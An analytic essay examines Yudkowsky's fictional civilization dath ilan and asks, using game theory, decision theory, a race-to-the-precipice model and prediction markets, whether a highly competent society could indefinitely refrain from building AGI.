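# Would a highly competent civilization keep itself from building AGI indefinitely?

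## What is dath ilan, and what does it do about AGI?

Dath ilan is a fictional world, a parallel Earth that the decision theorist and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about since 2014. Its technology is roughly level with Earth's, perhaps a little behind, but its people are much better at acting together. A few generations before most of the stories, its leaders concluded that some future technologies could kill everyone, artificial general intelligence above all. They slowed or stopped open work on these technologies, started a secret project, and told almost nobody why.

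Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers, or people generally, want. The case for refusing to build AGI rests on the possibility that someone will work out how to build it years before anyone works out how to align it. Yudkowsky gave his version of this case in September 2021 in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online chat with invited guests. He pictured a system that its owners could make more powerful just by adding computers, and a long period in which nobody had aligned it well enough to survive doing so. The owners would have to refrain from making it more powerful for that whole period, and so would every rival. He expected the next rival to arrive between three months and two years later, and he thought that even if the first three groups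 held back, the fourth would not.

Yudkowsky is close to certain that this path ends in everyone's death. A society could be much less sure and still decline to take it, since extinction is permanent and most of the benefits of AGI would still be available later.

Restraint here means a society's decision not to build AGI although it could learn how. Indefinite restraint has no fixed end date, though it may have a condition for ending, such as "once we know how to align it". Restraint is stable if it is likely to last as long as the people who set it up intend, despite others who want to break it. The usual worry is a coordination failure, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been by acting together. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky gives the example of AI researchers, who share the time left before AGI as a common resource. Every published advance uses up some of that time,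 but researchers publish anyway because it brings them status and higher salaries. Defection means breaking an agreement to hold back, which in dath ilan would mean working on forbidden AGI.

### From April Fools' joke to Planecrash

Dath ilan began as a partly serious joke. On April 1, 2014, Yudkowsky published "My April Fools Day Confession", whose narrator claims to be an average man from dath ilan who woke up in Yudkowsky's body. The narrator confesses that none of Yudkowsky's celebrated ideas were original, since they were common knowledge in dath ilan. He also recalls that nobody there ever talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, and concludes that a silence so complete must have been deliberate.

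On a later April 1, Yudkowsky took questions on Facebook in the same persona. Asked about the parallel Earth's biggest problem, he guessed AGI, on indirect evidence: nobody there discussed it, computing had advanced oddly slowly, and his schooling had somehow equipped him to draw the right conclusions as soon as someone on Earth mentioned it. That schooling emphasized two ideas from alignment research, orthogonality and Goodhart's curse. Orthogonality is the thesis that a very intelligent agent can have almost any goal. Goodhart's curse is the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it hard.

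Yudkowsky then rebuilt the world on a new premise, which the wiki entry *dath ilan* gives as "the median person is Eliezer Yudkowsky". Readers know this version mostly from glowfic, collaborative fiction in which authors take turns posting as their characters on a forum. Yudkowsky writes there as Iarwain, and Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* lists Alicorn, lintamande and Swimmer963 as co-authors on the shorter pieces. In a typical plot, one dath ilani arrives in a badly run world. Thellim, a matchmaker, arrives in a fantasy kingdom, and Merrin, an emergency medic, arrives in a much worse place.

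The longest of these works is *Planecrash*, also called *Project Lawful*, which Yudkowsky wrote with lintamande. It is about 1.8 million words long. Keltham, a young man from dath ilan, dies in an air crash and wakes in Cheliax, a medieval country ruled by Hell. His hosts set out to extract everything he knows so that they can conquer the world, according to TV Tropes' one-line summary of the plot. Keltham lectures them on logic and probability, and also explains how dath ilan works.

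Keltham and Thellim are ordinary citizens, so Civilization hides AGI from them too. Much of what the fiction contains about the restraint is therefore guesswork by characters who don't know about it.

### A society built to be competent

Dath ilan has about a billion people in a single worldwide society, called Civilization. It has one world government, Governance, and many cities with their own local rules. The average IQ is 143 in Earth terms, a score that roughly one person in five hundred reaches on Earth. The dath ilani reached this average through generations of "heritage optimization", in which Governance pays people it considers bright and altruistic to have more children but stops nobody else from having them. *dath ilan* explains the small population by theorizing that smarter and better-coordinated people could reach modern technology without first reaching Earth's numbers.

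Children in dath ilan routinely learn probability, decision theory and the game theory of cooperation. Anyone who designs a curriculum that lets the average child grasp the mathematics of cooperation at a younger age can expect to get very rich.

The political system is designed to keep power visible and easy to take back. Each voter gives their vote to a Delegate. A Delegate needs at least fifty votes to count, and their influence per vote starts to shrink above two hundred, so that voters can know their Delegate and get an answer from them. Delegates choose Electors, Electors choose Representatives, and the nine people with the most votes behind them become the Legislators. A voter can withdraw support instantly but must wait sixty days before giving it to someone new, so a bad politician can lose power quickly but a charismatic one can't gain it overnight. Every regulation needs a living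 Legislator who has read it aloud and taken personal responsibility for it. People also practise overthrowing the government at an annual festival. Counting those rehearsals, Civilization spends more on being able to defeat its own military, in case the military becomes corrupt, than on the military itself.

The Keepers are an order of highly trained reasoners who operate alongside Governance. Everyone else trusts them to check Governance and to handle infohazards, meaning true information that causes harm when it spreads. For example, a Keeper can block the dismissal of the head of the military, in case politicians try to punish that officer for refusing to crush the population. Dath ilan's counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, told the Keepers about her idea for nuclear weapons before she told Governance.

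The dath ilani use prediction markets everywhere to answer everyday questions of fact. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the prices indicate its probability. In the story *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, an airliner loses all its radio links over the ocean, and within minutes the captain tells passengers which steward can run an emergency market and asks whether there is a Keeper on board.

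When people die, Civilization freezes them for later revival. About a hundred people a year die in ways that prevent this. The frozen have a 97% chance of being revived, according to a long-range prediction market open to the Keepers.

This amounts to an unusually high degree of civilizational competence, meaning a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, make good collective decisions and carry them out. According to TV Tropes, the lower-case name reflects a limit the dath ilani set on it. In their language a person's name carries a marker of agency, and they leave it off the name of their world because they decided together that they did not want to become a hivemind.

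### The measures against AGI

Yudkowsky narrates the turning point in a passage set a few generations before Thellim's time. The highest of the Keepers meets the nine Legislators in secret, and together they call the 324 Representatives into a closed emergency session. (By Keltham's account, there are about a thousand Representatives in his day.) The Keeper tells the Representatives that the universe has turned out to be harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

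Under her program, several major technologies would be controlled, slowed or halted outright. Governance would enforce these limits with electronic surveillance far more pervasive than anyone had ever considered allowing. About a fifth of all the smart people in the world, including those not yet born, would appear to burn out or retire, then work in private on a new project under maximum security. She doesn't explain her reasoning, saying that doing so before any safeguards against leaks exist would add to the danger. The Representatives go along with her after she kills herself.

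The phrase about people not yet born matters because it shows that she is asking for talent to be diverted in every generation, with no end date.

Dath ilan gives computing special treatment, but the details differ between versions. The 2014 narrator says only that progress in computers stalled about ten years before his departure, and that dath ilan could surely have made faster chips if the "serious people" had thought it wise. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky says he had written about something much more drastic, a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. In *Planecrash*, Keltham also remembers the Keepers betting against a plan to teach average children more computer science. They gave no reason beyond a forecast that people would later vote it a bad idea, and he assumed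 that the subject must damage some people's thinking.

Other details changed too. In the 2014 version, the serious people and the "shadarak" keep the secret; the Keepers come later. The first version has no hidden history, but in the later one Civilization has put away its old books and mothballed its old cities. The later version also hides more of the theory behind AI. The 2014 narrator recalls a surprising amount of public discussion of agents that can modify themselves, and guesses that the planners wanted as many people as possible to examine the mathematics their AI developers were using. In the later version, Keltham realizes that he knows no standard speculations about superhuman agents, and finds this strange because so many people could have come up with them. Yudkowsky may have added the secrecy to improve the plot, or he may have come to think that hiding the conclusion while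 publishing the premises wouldn't work.

Nobody in these texts has given up AGI permanently. The 2014 version mentions AI developers working on a theory that the planners want checked. The later version has the secret project and the hidden base, which dath ilan would have little reason to build if it wanted no powerful computers. Yudkowsky has also told a reader that he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment. Dath ilan is therefore holding off on AGI until the project succeeds, and the delay is indefinite because nobody can say when that will be.

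Dath ilan backs its waiting with force, and the fiction shows this most plainly in aviation, which Civilization regulates openly. In *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, almost everyone would like to keep uninsured aircraft away from their home. One household could hardly afford to buy that right over ten kilometers of sky, but because nearly everyone wants it, the whole planet rents the air rights together through a small yearly payment per person. Anyone who wants different rules may bid against the rest, but no faction has ever bid enough. Inventors test their machines in a region called Crashland, which has contracted for special rules in its own airspace. Even there, an aircraft needs a schedule, a license and a tamper-proof transponder. A plane whose transponder fails is in danger near big cities and nuclear plants, some of which probably have surface-to-air missiles.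 The people operating them would shoot down a plane with 175 passengers if they calculated that it was the better choice. Reactors and biotechnology labs have their own worldwide regulatory regimes.

Dath ilan's system of government is a tidy account of how free people might consent to a rule that nobody can escape. Very little of it applies to AGI, because the public doesn't know about the restriction and so can't bid against it or raise it with their Delegates. The nearest thing to a Crashland for AI is the secret project, which the public doesn't know about either.

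### Three claims that readers run together

Dath ilan can be read as an argument that building AGI before anyone can align it would be insane, so a sane civilization wouldn't do it. That argument contains three claims, which need different kinds of support.

The mildest claim is that a sane society would *choose* restraint. This is difficult to dispute if alignment is hard and unaligned AGI would probably kill everyone. But in Yudkowsky's story, a few hundred officials made the choice without asking the dath ilani public, and the Representatives among them voted without hearing the reasons. Perhaps a billion well-informed people would have voted the same way.

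A society could make the right choice and still fail to stick to it. Whether it fails depends on how many years the wait lasts and on the yearly failure risk, which is the chance that the restraint breaks in a given year if it has held until then. General intelligence both helps and hurts here. If IQ scores in dath ilan are spread around the average as they are on Earth, more than a million people there have an IQ above 188. They are the people most likely to solve alignment, but any of them who came to disagree with the policy would also be unusually well equipped to get around it.

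Dath ilan is a poor test of the boldest claim, that competence *alone* would be enough to keep a civilization from building AGI indefinitely, because Yudkowsky gave it other advantages. It already had a single world government when the danger was discovered, so no rival state could race ahead. Its selection program favored altruism as well as intelligence. The founding premise probably makes its people more alike than Earth's; one early reader complained that it felt less like a world of economists than like a world in which everyone agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dath ilan also relies on surveillance, secrecy and a monopoly on powerful computers, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint comes from good judgment.

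Some readers doubt that it would do much. One gave the example of a regulator responsible for keeping bad drugs off the market and a company that will go bankrupt if its drug isn't approved. If everyone were cleverer, the regulator would tolerate fewer errors, but the company would get better at hiding them, and patients would be no better off. Another reader answered that people who all understood incentives that well would not put up with such an arrangement for long. The two disagree about whether competent people could change the incentives they face or only respond to them more skillfully, and the answer matters a great deal for AGI.

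Yudkowsky does not offer dath ilan as a plan for Earth. In the 2021 chat, a guest asked whether his gloom came mainly from technical problems or from coordination problems. He said it was mainly technical, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards. The guest objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity as a whole was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied by bringing up dath ilan and its hidden base, and added that "Earth was never going to go down that route". The guest had a point, because Yudkowsky could call the problem technical only after ruling out coordination on dath ilan's scale. In his preface to the transcript, he passes on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that this kind of gloom can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible won't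 attempt it.

### What the stories can be evidence for

Readers have argued online about whether any of this deserves serious analysis. Skeptics say a policy in a story succeeds because the author wrote it that way, so dath ilan's flourishing is no evidence that secret projects and a computing freeze are good ideas. Some add that Yudkowsky himself has warned against generalizing from fictional evidence.

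The main defense is that Yudkowsky writes "rational fiction", in which most events are what he believes would really follow from the premise. One defender estimated that the stories are roughly 30% incidental world-building and 70% deliberate illustration of what good coordination can do. After pushback, the defender weakened this claim considerably, and compared the stories to an answer Yudkowsky might give if asked for a world in which humanity solves alignment. Yudkowsky would describe an implausible world in far too much detail, and the useful part would be something like "with unlimited ability to coordinate, we could probably do it".

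The retreat seems right, though it gives up slightly too much. Rational fiction is decent evidence of what its author believes, and here the author's beliefs are informative. Yudkowsky could make his people as wise as he liked, yet he still gave them pervasive surveillance, a hidden base and a false story about where clever people go when they retire. Evidently he did not expect wisdom alone to hold AGI back. He could be wrong about that in either direction, and the stories cannot settle it because he decides who defects in dath ilan.

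Fiction can also make a vague hope specific enough for other people to check, if the author describes the mechanism. Yudkowsky does this for air safety and voting, where a reader can ask who pays, who enforces the rule and what happens to a dissenter. He did it much less in the Facebook session, and readers were frustrated that so many answers amounted to "we're better at coordinating, so that doesn't happen". One of them remarked that it is a lot easier to describe the results of a well-run system than to describe how to run it.

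## Would people trained to cooperate still race to build AGI?

Game theorists explain many races with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both can work this out, so both defect and get 1 each. They could have had 3 each if they had both been "less wise", as Yudkowsky puts it in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*.

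Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation would leave both better off, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting. In Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a fictional expert says the dilemma is the simplest case of 38% of everything wrong with the modern world.

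If the players are two AGI projects, cooperating means holding back and defecting means building. Each project would most like to build AGI while its rival holds back, and least like to hold back while its rival builds. Each would rather they both hold back than both build.

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if a project expects to gain from building. Suppose a lone builder sees a probability *d* that its AGI kills everyone, and count that outcome as 0. Building alone is then worth 5(1 − *d*), which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once *d* passes 40%. Above that level, neither project wants to build if the other refrains, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A race remains possible, because a project might still build out of fear that its rival is about to. But two projects that both see the danger, and trust each other to see it, can keep refraining. The prisoner's dilemma remains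 for projects that think the risk is lower or want the prize more.

### How a race uses up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a later stage, when several teams have already decided to build AI and must choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

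The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

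Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It drops its safety just far enough to make catching up a bad bet for the runner-up, so a narrow lead is dangerous. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
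|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in the model. So does adding teams, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners. Letting teams know everyone's strength can be safer than letting each know only its own, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little.

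That is a problem for a society like dath ilan, which measures everything and bets on it in public. If it had any rival projects, good forecasts of who was ahead would make AGI development less safe.

The model also assumes a less dangerous situation than the one Yudkowsky fears, because any team in it can be completely safe if it is willing to be slow. If nobody knows how to align an AGI, no team can be completely safe, however slowly it works. Teams in the model also can't decline to build, so it explains why racers give up whatever safety they could have had, but is of little use for predicting whether they would start racing.

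### One government, or one shared decision

Dath ilan has two remedies for races, one of which is its world government. In the story passages collected in *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment*, the highest Keeper has no foreign power to bargain with, and the one authorized project has no competitors. In the race model, this means *n*, the number of competing teams, is one, as long as nobody starts a second project in secret.

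The other remedy is education. According to *dath ilan*, everyone there learns about Nash equilibria at age nine, along with the idea that getting past them is a shared and virtuous effort. The dath ilani also learn the more unusual habit of choosing as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do.

On Earth, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each knows the other is rational. On this view, they will reach the same answer, as two good students would when given the same sum, so realistically they will either both cooperate or both defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality", and the essays in *Sanity and Survival* (1985) apply it to cooperation and nuclear war. Hofstadter held that knowing the other player thinks much like you is enough to justify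 cooperating, but most decision theorists would dispute this.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state the idea more carefully in *Functional Decision Theory*. They imagine a woman playing against her psychological twin. The two know that they reason the same way, but they sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

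Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent picks the act that causes the best results. The woman's act doesn't affect what happens in the other room, so she defects for the extra $1,000. Her twin does the same, and they leave with $1,000 each. Under functional decision theory, she treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best. Her twin computes the same function, so they will reach the same conclusion. She therefore cooperates, and they leave with $1,000,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither influences the other.

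Unlike twins, ordinary people may choose differently, so suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *q*. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gets you 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*q*. Defecting gets you 1 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating has the higher average when 3*q* is greater than 5 − 4*q*, which means when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

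Caring about the other player lowers the *q* needed to justify cooperating. If you value each point they get at a quarter of one of your own, *q* only has to exceed 60%. If you value their points at more than two thirds of your own, you should cooperate whatever they do. After generations of selection for altruism, dath ilani would need less similarity than people on Earth to cooperate.

When measuring *q*, only matching choices that come from shared reasoning count toward the 5/7. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two systems that compute the same function from two that merely happen to match, like a pink calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo. Painting one green would not change the other's color. Similarly, if two dath ilani usually cooperate because they learned the same manners as children, one could defect without changing the other's choice.

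Functional decision theory also requires reasoning about impossible cases, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that, which its inventors call its main drawback. The woman asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different answer, but a mathematical function can't give a different answer, any more than 6288 + 1048 can. People seem to manage this kind of reasoning informally when they think about how others will predict them.

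### Programs that can check each other

The best evidence that this kind of cooperation can work comes from computer programs. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies one-round prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's source code.

Two researchers in the 1980s had already found a crude solution, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but it is far too picky. One wrote his version in BASIC and the other wrote his as a logical formula, so their programs would have defected against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a more extreme example, in which adding a comment to one copy's code ends the cooperation.

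LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that could identify a cooperative partner without having played it before. Their simplest one, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual defection also looks consistent with that rule, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, which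 would make the statement true. This can be proved from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem the statement itself is provable. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would score 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this by pointing out that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for being mild. Similarly, good reasoners could cooperate with one another on AGI and still exploit a society that held back no matter what anyone else did.

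LaVictoire and colleagues say these theorems do not yet imply that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-round dilemmas. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. The 2016 paper on bounded agents eased the computing problem by extending the result to programs with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot as its model of how programs reach a stable agreement.

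Governments and companies may be closer to these programs than individuals are, because outsiders can sometimes read their rules. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies institutions that can fully see each other's true procedures. It gives examples of designs that look likely to defect against each other but cooperate, and of the reverse. If specialists can't reliably guess the result of a single game under perfect transparency, publishing every institution's rules would still leave some of their behavior hard to predict.

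Cooperation is harder with more than two players. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a longer version of the same work, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues list such games as an open problem. They remark that it is easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to split a fixed prize that a majority can award. AGI is a prize of that sort, and many parties would claim it.

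### What people can't copy from the programs

A dath ilani can know that her neighbor was taught the same lessons, but she can't check the neighbor's current reasoning the way one program can read another's source code. One writer on one-round dilemmas suspects that the useful correlation between two ordinary people is extremely small, because anyone who has watched others play already knows most of what their own choice could tell them. Dath ilan's common schooling should raise that correlation, though nobody can say whether it would exceed 5/7. Even a high *q* with the typical citizen wouldn't be enough to prevent AGI, since a single project can break the restraint.

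Similar reasoning doesn't guarantee similar choices either, because people can have different goals. A dath ilani who wants AGI in her own lifetime and one who is happy to wait a thousand years could reason identically and still make opposite choices.

In Yudkowsky's *Planecrash*, Civilization doesn't expect this sort of reasoning to fully satisfy people, even in ordinary elections. Keltham says that every voter has, in principle, a "decision-cohort" of people whose votes change along with theirs, and that the cohort is probably large. Under functional decision theory, this is a good reason to vote, because you are in effect deciding for the whole cohort. But he adds that some more basic part of a person won't feel this, and will feel powerless if their only influence is through an election that one vote almost never decides. Dath ilan addresses this with a system of Delegates, which gives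 every voter someone to talk to.

In an Arbital dialogue, an imaginary journalist asks whether the new decision theory solves the coordination problem for all of human civilization. The expert emphatically says no and claims only incremental progress.

### The round after AGI

Most cooperation on Earth doesn't require exotic decision theory, because people interact repeatedly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how repeating a game can make cooperation an equilibrium if the players have suitable expectations. One norm that creates such expectations is tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

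The arithmetic is easiest with a harsher rule, under which both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Let each round count for *w* times as much as the one before it, with *w* between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *w* is 0.5 or more. Patient people can therefore sustain cooperation even if they are entirely selfish.

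AGI could break this cooperation, because the first project to succeed might become too powerful for anyone to punish. Suppose it then collects 5 in every round from now on. Defecting is worth 5/(1 − *w*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *w*) from cooperating, however patient the players are. Defection wins here because the gain is permanent. If a successful defection ended the game after a single payoff of 5, cooperation would need a *w* of only 0.4, since the defector would also lose its own future payoffs. A builder who expects to control AGI is in the first situation, while one who expects it to kill everyone is in roughly the second.

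Repeated interaction can still help sustain cooperation before anyone builds AGI. Building it takes a lot of work, so rivals can punish a project while it still has something to lose, but only if they notice in time that it is hiring researchers and buying computers. They can increase the punishment by linking AGI to other dealings, much as countries link negotiations through the World Trade Organization, so that a cheater loses trade too.

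Yudkowsky's decision theory is supposed to cover cases where punishment is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A selfish causal decision theorist knows she would have no reason to pay once she reached the city. The driver can tell, and leaves her to die. A functional decision theorist pays, because the reasoning that determines whether she pays in the city also determines whether the driver believes her in the desert.

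A dath ilani who thought like this would keep a promise not to build AGI, even if no one could stop or punish her once she broke it. But the argument depends on the driver being good at spotting liars. If the driver were easy to fool, a passenger who planned not to pay would still get the lift, and functional decision theory would give her no reason to pay.

Deterrence raises a similar unresolved problem. Yudkowsky thinks good reasoners should ignore threats, so that nobody gains by making them, but should also commit to punishing defectors. One reader of *Planecrash* pointed out that one side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other, and that the book never gives the mathematics for telling them apart. Two groups of excellent reasoners could each conclude that the other was bluffing.

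### Do smarter people escape traps or just play them harder?

Readers of Yudkowsky's Facebook session argued about this in general terms. One side held that smarter people in conflicting roles, such as at a regulator and a drug company, would only play those roles harder. A reader on this side added that some things may work on Earth only because regulators get tired and police officers forget half the laws. Another warned that clumsy institutions can be hard to cheat. Replacing juries with expert detectives, an apparently obvious improvement, might send many innocent people to prison because detectives rarely learn when they were wrong.

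The optimists replied that traps depend on people not recognizing them. If the average citizen understood basic economics, the prisoner's dilemma and coordinated action, most traps would disappear or never form. For example, officials couldn't win support for housing rules that ignore supply and demand. People would still compete, but few contests would leave everyone worse off on balance.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about guessing where a society will or won't be effective at pursuing some widely desired goal, and it offers a way to test both positions. It sorts the causes of failure into three groups. Decision-makers may gain little from deciding well, or they may be unable to reliably learn what they need to know. The third cause, which Yudkowsky stresses most, is that a society can be stuck in one Nash equilibrium when a better one exists.

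The optimists' case is strongest for that last group. Arbital describes a scientific journal that charges each university $20,000 a year. Researchers send it their best papers because it is prestigious, and it is prestigious because they send it their best papers. A free journal would be just as stable if everyone switched at once. Nobody would be tempted to switch back, so the hard part is getting everyone to move together, which common knowledge helps with. Keltham claims that if a tyranny ever arose in dath ilan, people would wait for an obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse, and all rebel at once.

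Electric cars involved another trap of this kind. According to *dath ilan*, battery cars needed automatic driving to be practical, automatic driving needed simple, predictable tunnels, and tunnels needed cars without exhaust fumes. Earth stayed stuck in that circle for years, but dath ilan's Civilization built all three together, first in a test city, and nobody had a reason to go back.

The skeptics' case is stronger when decision-makers don't bear the results of their decisions. A drug regulator who understands economics can see exactly which approvals would endanger her career, but her incentives stay the same. The optimists can fairly reply that voters could change those incentives if they understood them. However, voters also need to know what is going on, and education alone won't give them facts that somebody is withholding. Their own government is withholding most of the facts about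 AGI.

For people who agree that the danger is high, AGI resembles the case of the journals. Restraint is stable once everyone expects it, and dath ilan's training is close to ideal for creating that expectation. But for someone who puts the danger at 10% and expects to keep the winnings, building alone is worth 4.5, against 3 for restraint. That person has had the same training as everyone else and correctly sees a prisoner's dilemma. Economic literacy would solve many of Earth's traps, but not this one as long as such people exist.

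Civilization could try to remove the problem by merging everyone's choices into one. Keltham describes its ideal as a giant agent made of everybody in the world, acting together and dividing the gains fairly, but he immediately adds that the dath ilani would shut the whole thing down if they got close to that ideal. They leave nearly all decisions to individuals and local groups, within shared rules, so they accept that some people will reach their own conclusions about AGI.

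## Could prediction markets tell a society when to wait and when to build?

The dath ilani make most decisions separately, but they share forecasts by betting. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new bridge opens on time and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 10 cents by buying at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 50% expects to profit by selling at that price, which pushes it down. If trading settles at 65 cents, onlookers can read that as a 65% chance. Traders who overrate their knowledge lose money and tend to stop trading, so the price comes to reflect the forecasts of people who know more.

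Prediction markets work well on Earth for some questions. *Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists cases where betting odds beat racetrack experts, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and an internal market at Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. Traders can learn from their mistakes on all of these questions because they settle quickly and come up repeatedly, but a society gets no such practice with AGI.

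Hanson wants to use markets to choose policies as well as to forecast events. Under his proposed system of government, futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare that officials can calculate later. Traders then bet separately on what the measure will be with a proposed policy and without it. If the estimate with the policy is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law. Traders get their money back on bets about the option not taken.

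Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) gives an example of what such markets could add. A scandal raised the odds that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out from 9% to 96%. On the same day, the Democrats' chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. A 9-point rise in the chance of winning alongside an 87-point rise in the odds of his dropping out suggests that replacing him increased the party's chance of winning by about ten points. With Hanson's called-off bets, the party could have seen that estimate before the scandal. According to Marginal Revolution, the world is still decades away from using decision markets of this kind.

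Under futarchy, people still vote on goals. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to change how democracies gather information but not how they settle values. Suppose the markets forecast that building AGI now would carry a 5% risk of extinction but end aging 40 years sooner. Whether building now counts as an improvement depends on the welfare measure, and well-informed people could disagree about which measure to use. Dath ilan's public couldn't hold this vote, because most people there don't know that AGI is an option.

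### Nobody collects on the end of the world

A contract that pays $1 if AGI kills everyone is worthless even to someone who expects that to happen, because they wouldn't be alive to collect. One reader who hopes that prediction markets could coordinate the world against AGI suggests paying the pessimist first. Bob, who expects the world to survive, gives Alice, the pessimist, $50,000 today. If the world is still here in five years, Alice gives Bob $200,000.

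At 5% interest, $50,000 today is equivalent to $63,814 in five years. If *p* is the chance of doom, Alice expects to repay $200,000 × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is about 68%, so Alice should take the deal if she thinks doom is likelier than that, and Bob should if he thinks it is less likely. In a busy market, the terms would shift until lenders and borrowers balanced, and anyone could work out a forecast from them.

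This assumes that both of them would spend the money rather than save it. If Alice saves hers, she either dies without spending it or owes three times what it has grown to. If Bob would have saved his anyway, he loses nothing by lending it, because doom would wipe out his savings too. He should accept Alice's terms even if he thinks doom is 90% likely. Savers like Bob would compete to make these loans, which would push the terms towards those of an ordinary loan whatever the savers believed about doom. Alice's deal works out at 32% interest a year, so she should first borrow all she can from a bank, since doom would cancel that debt too.

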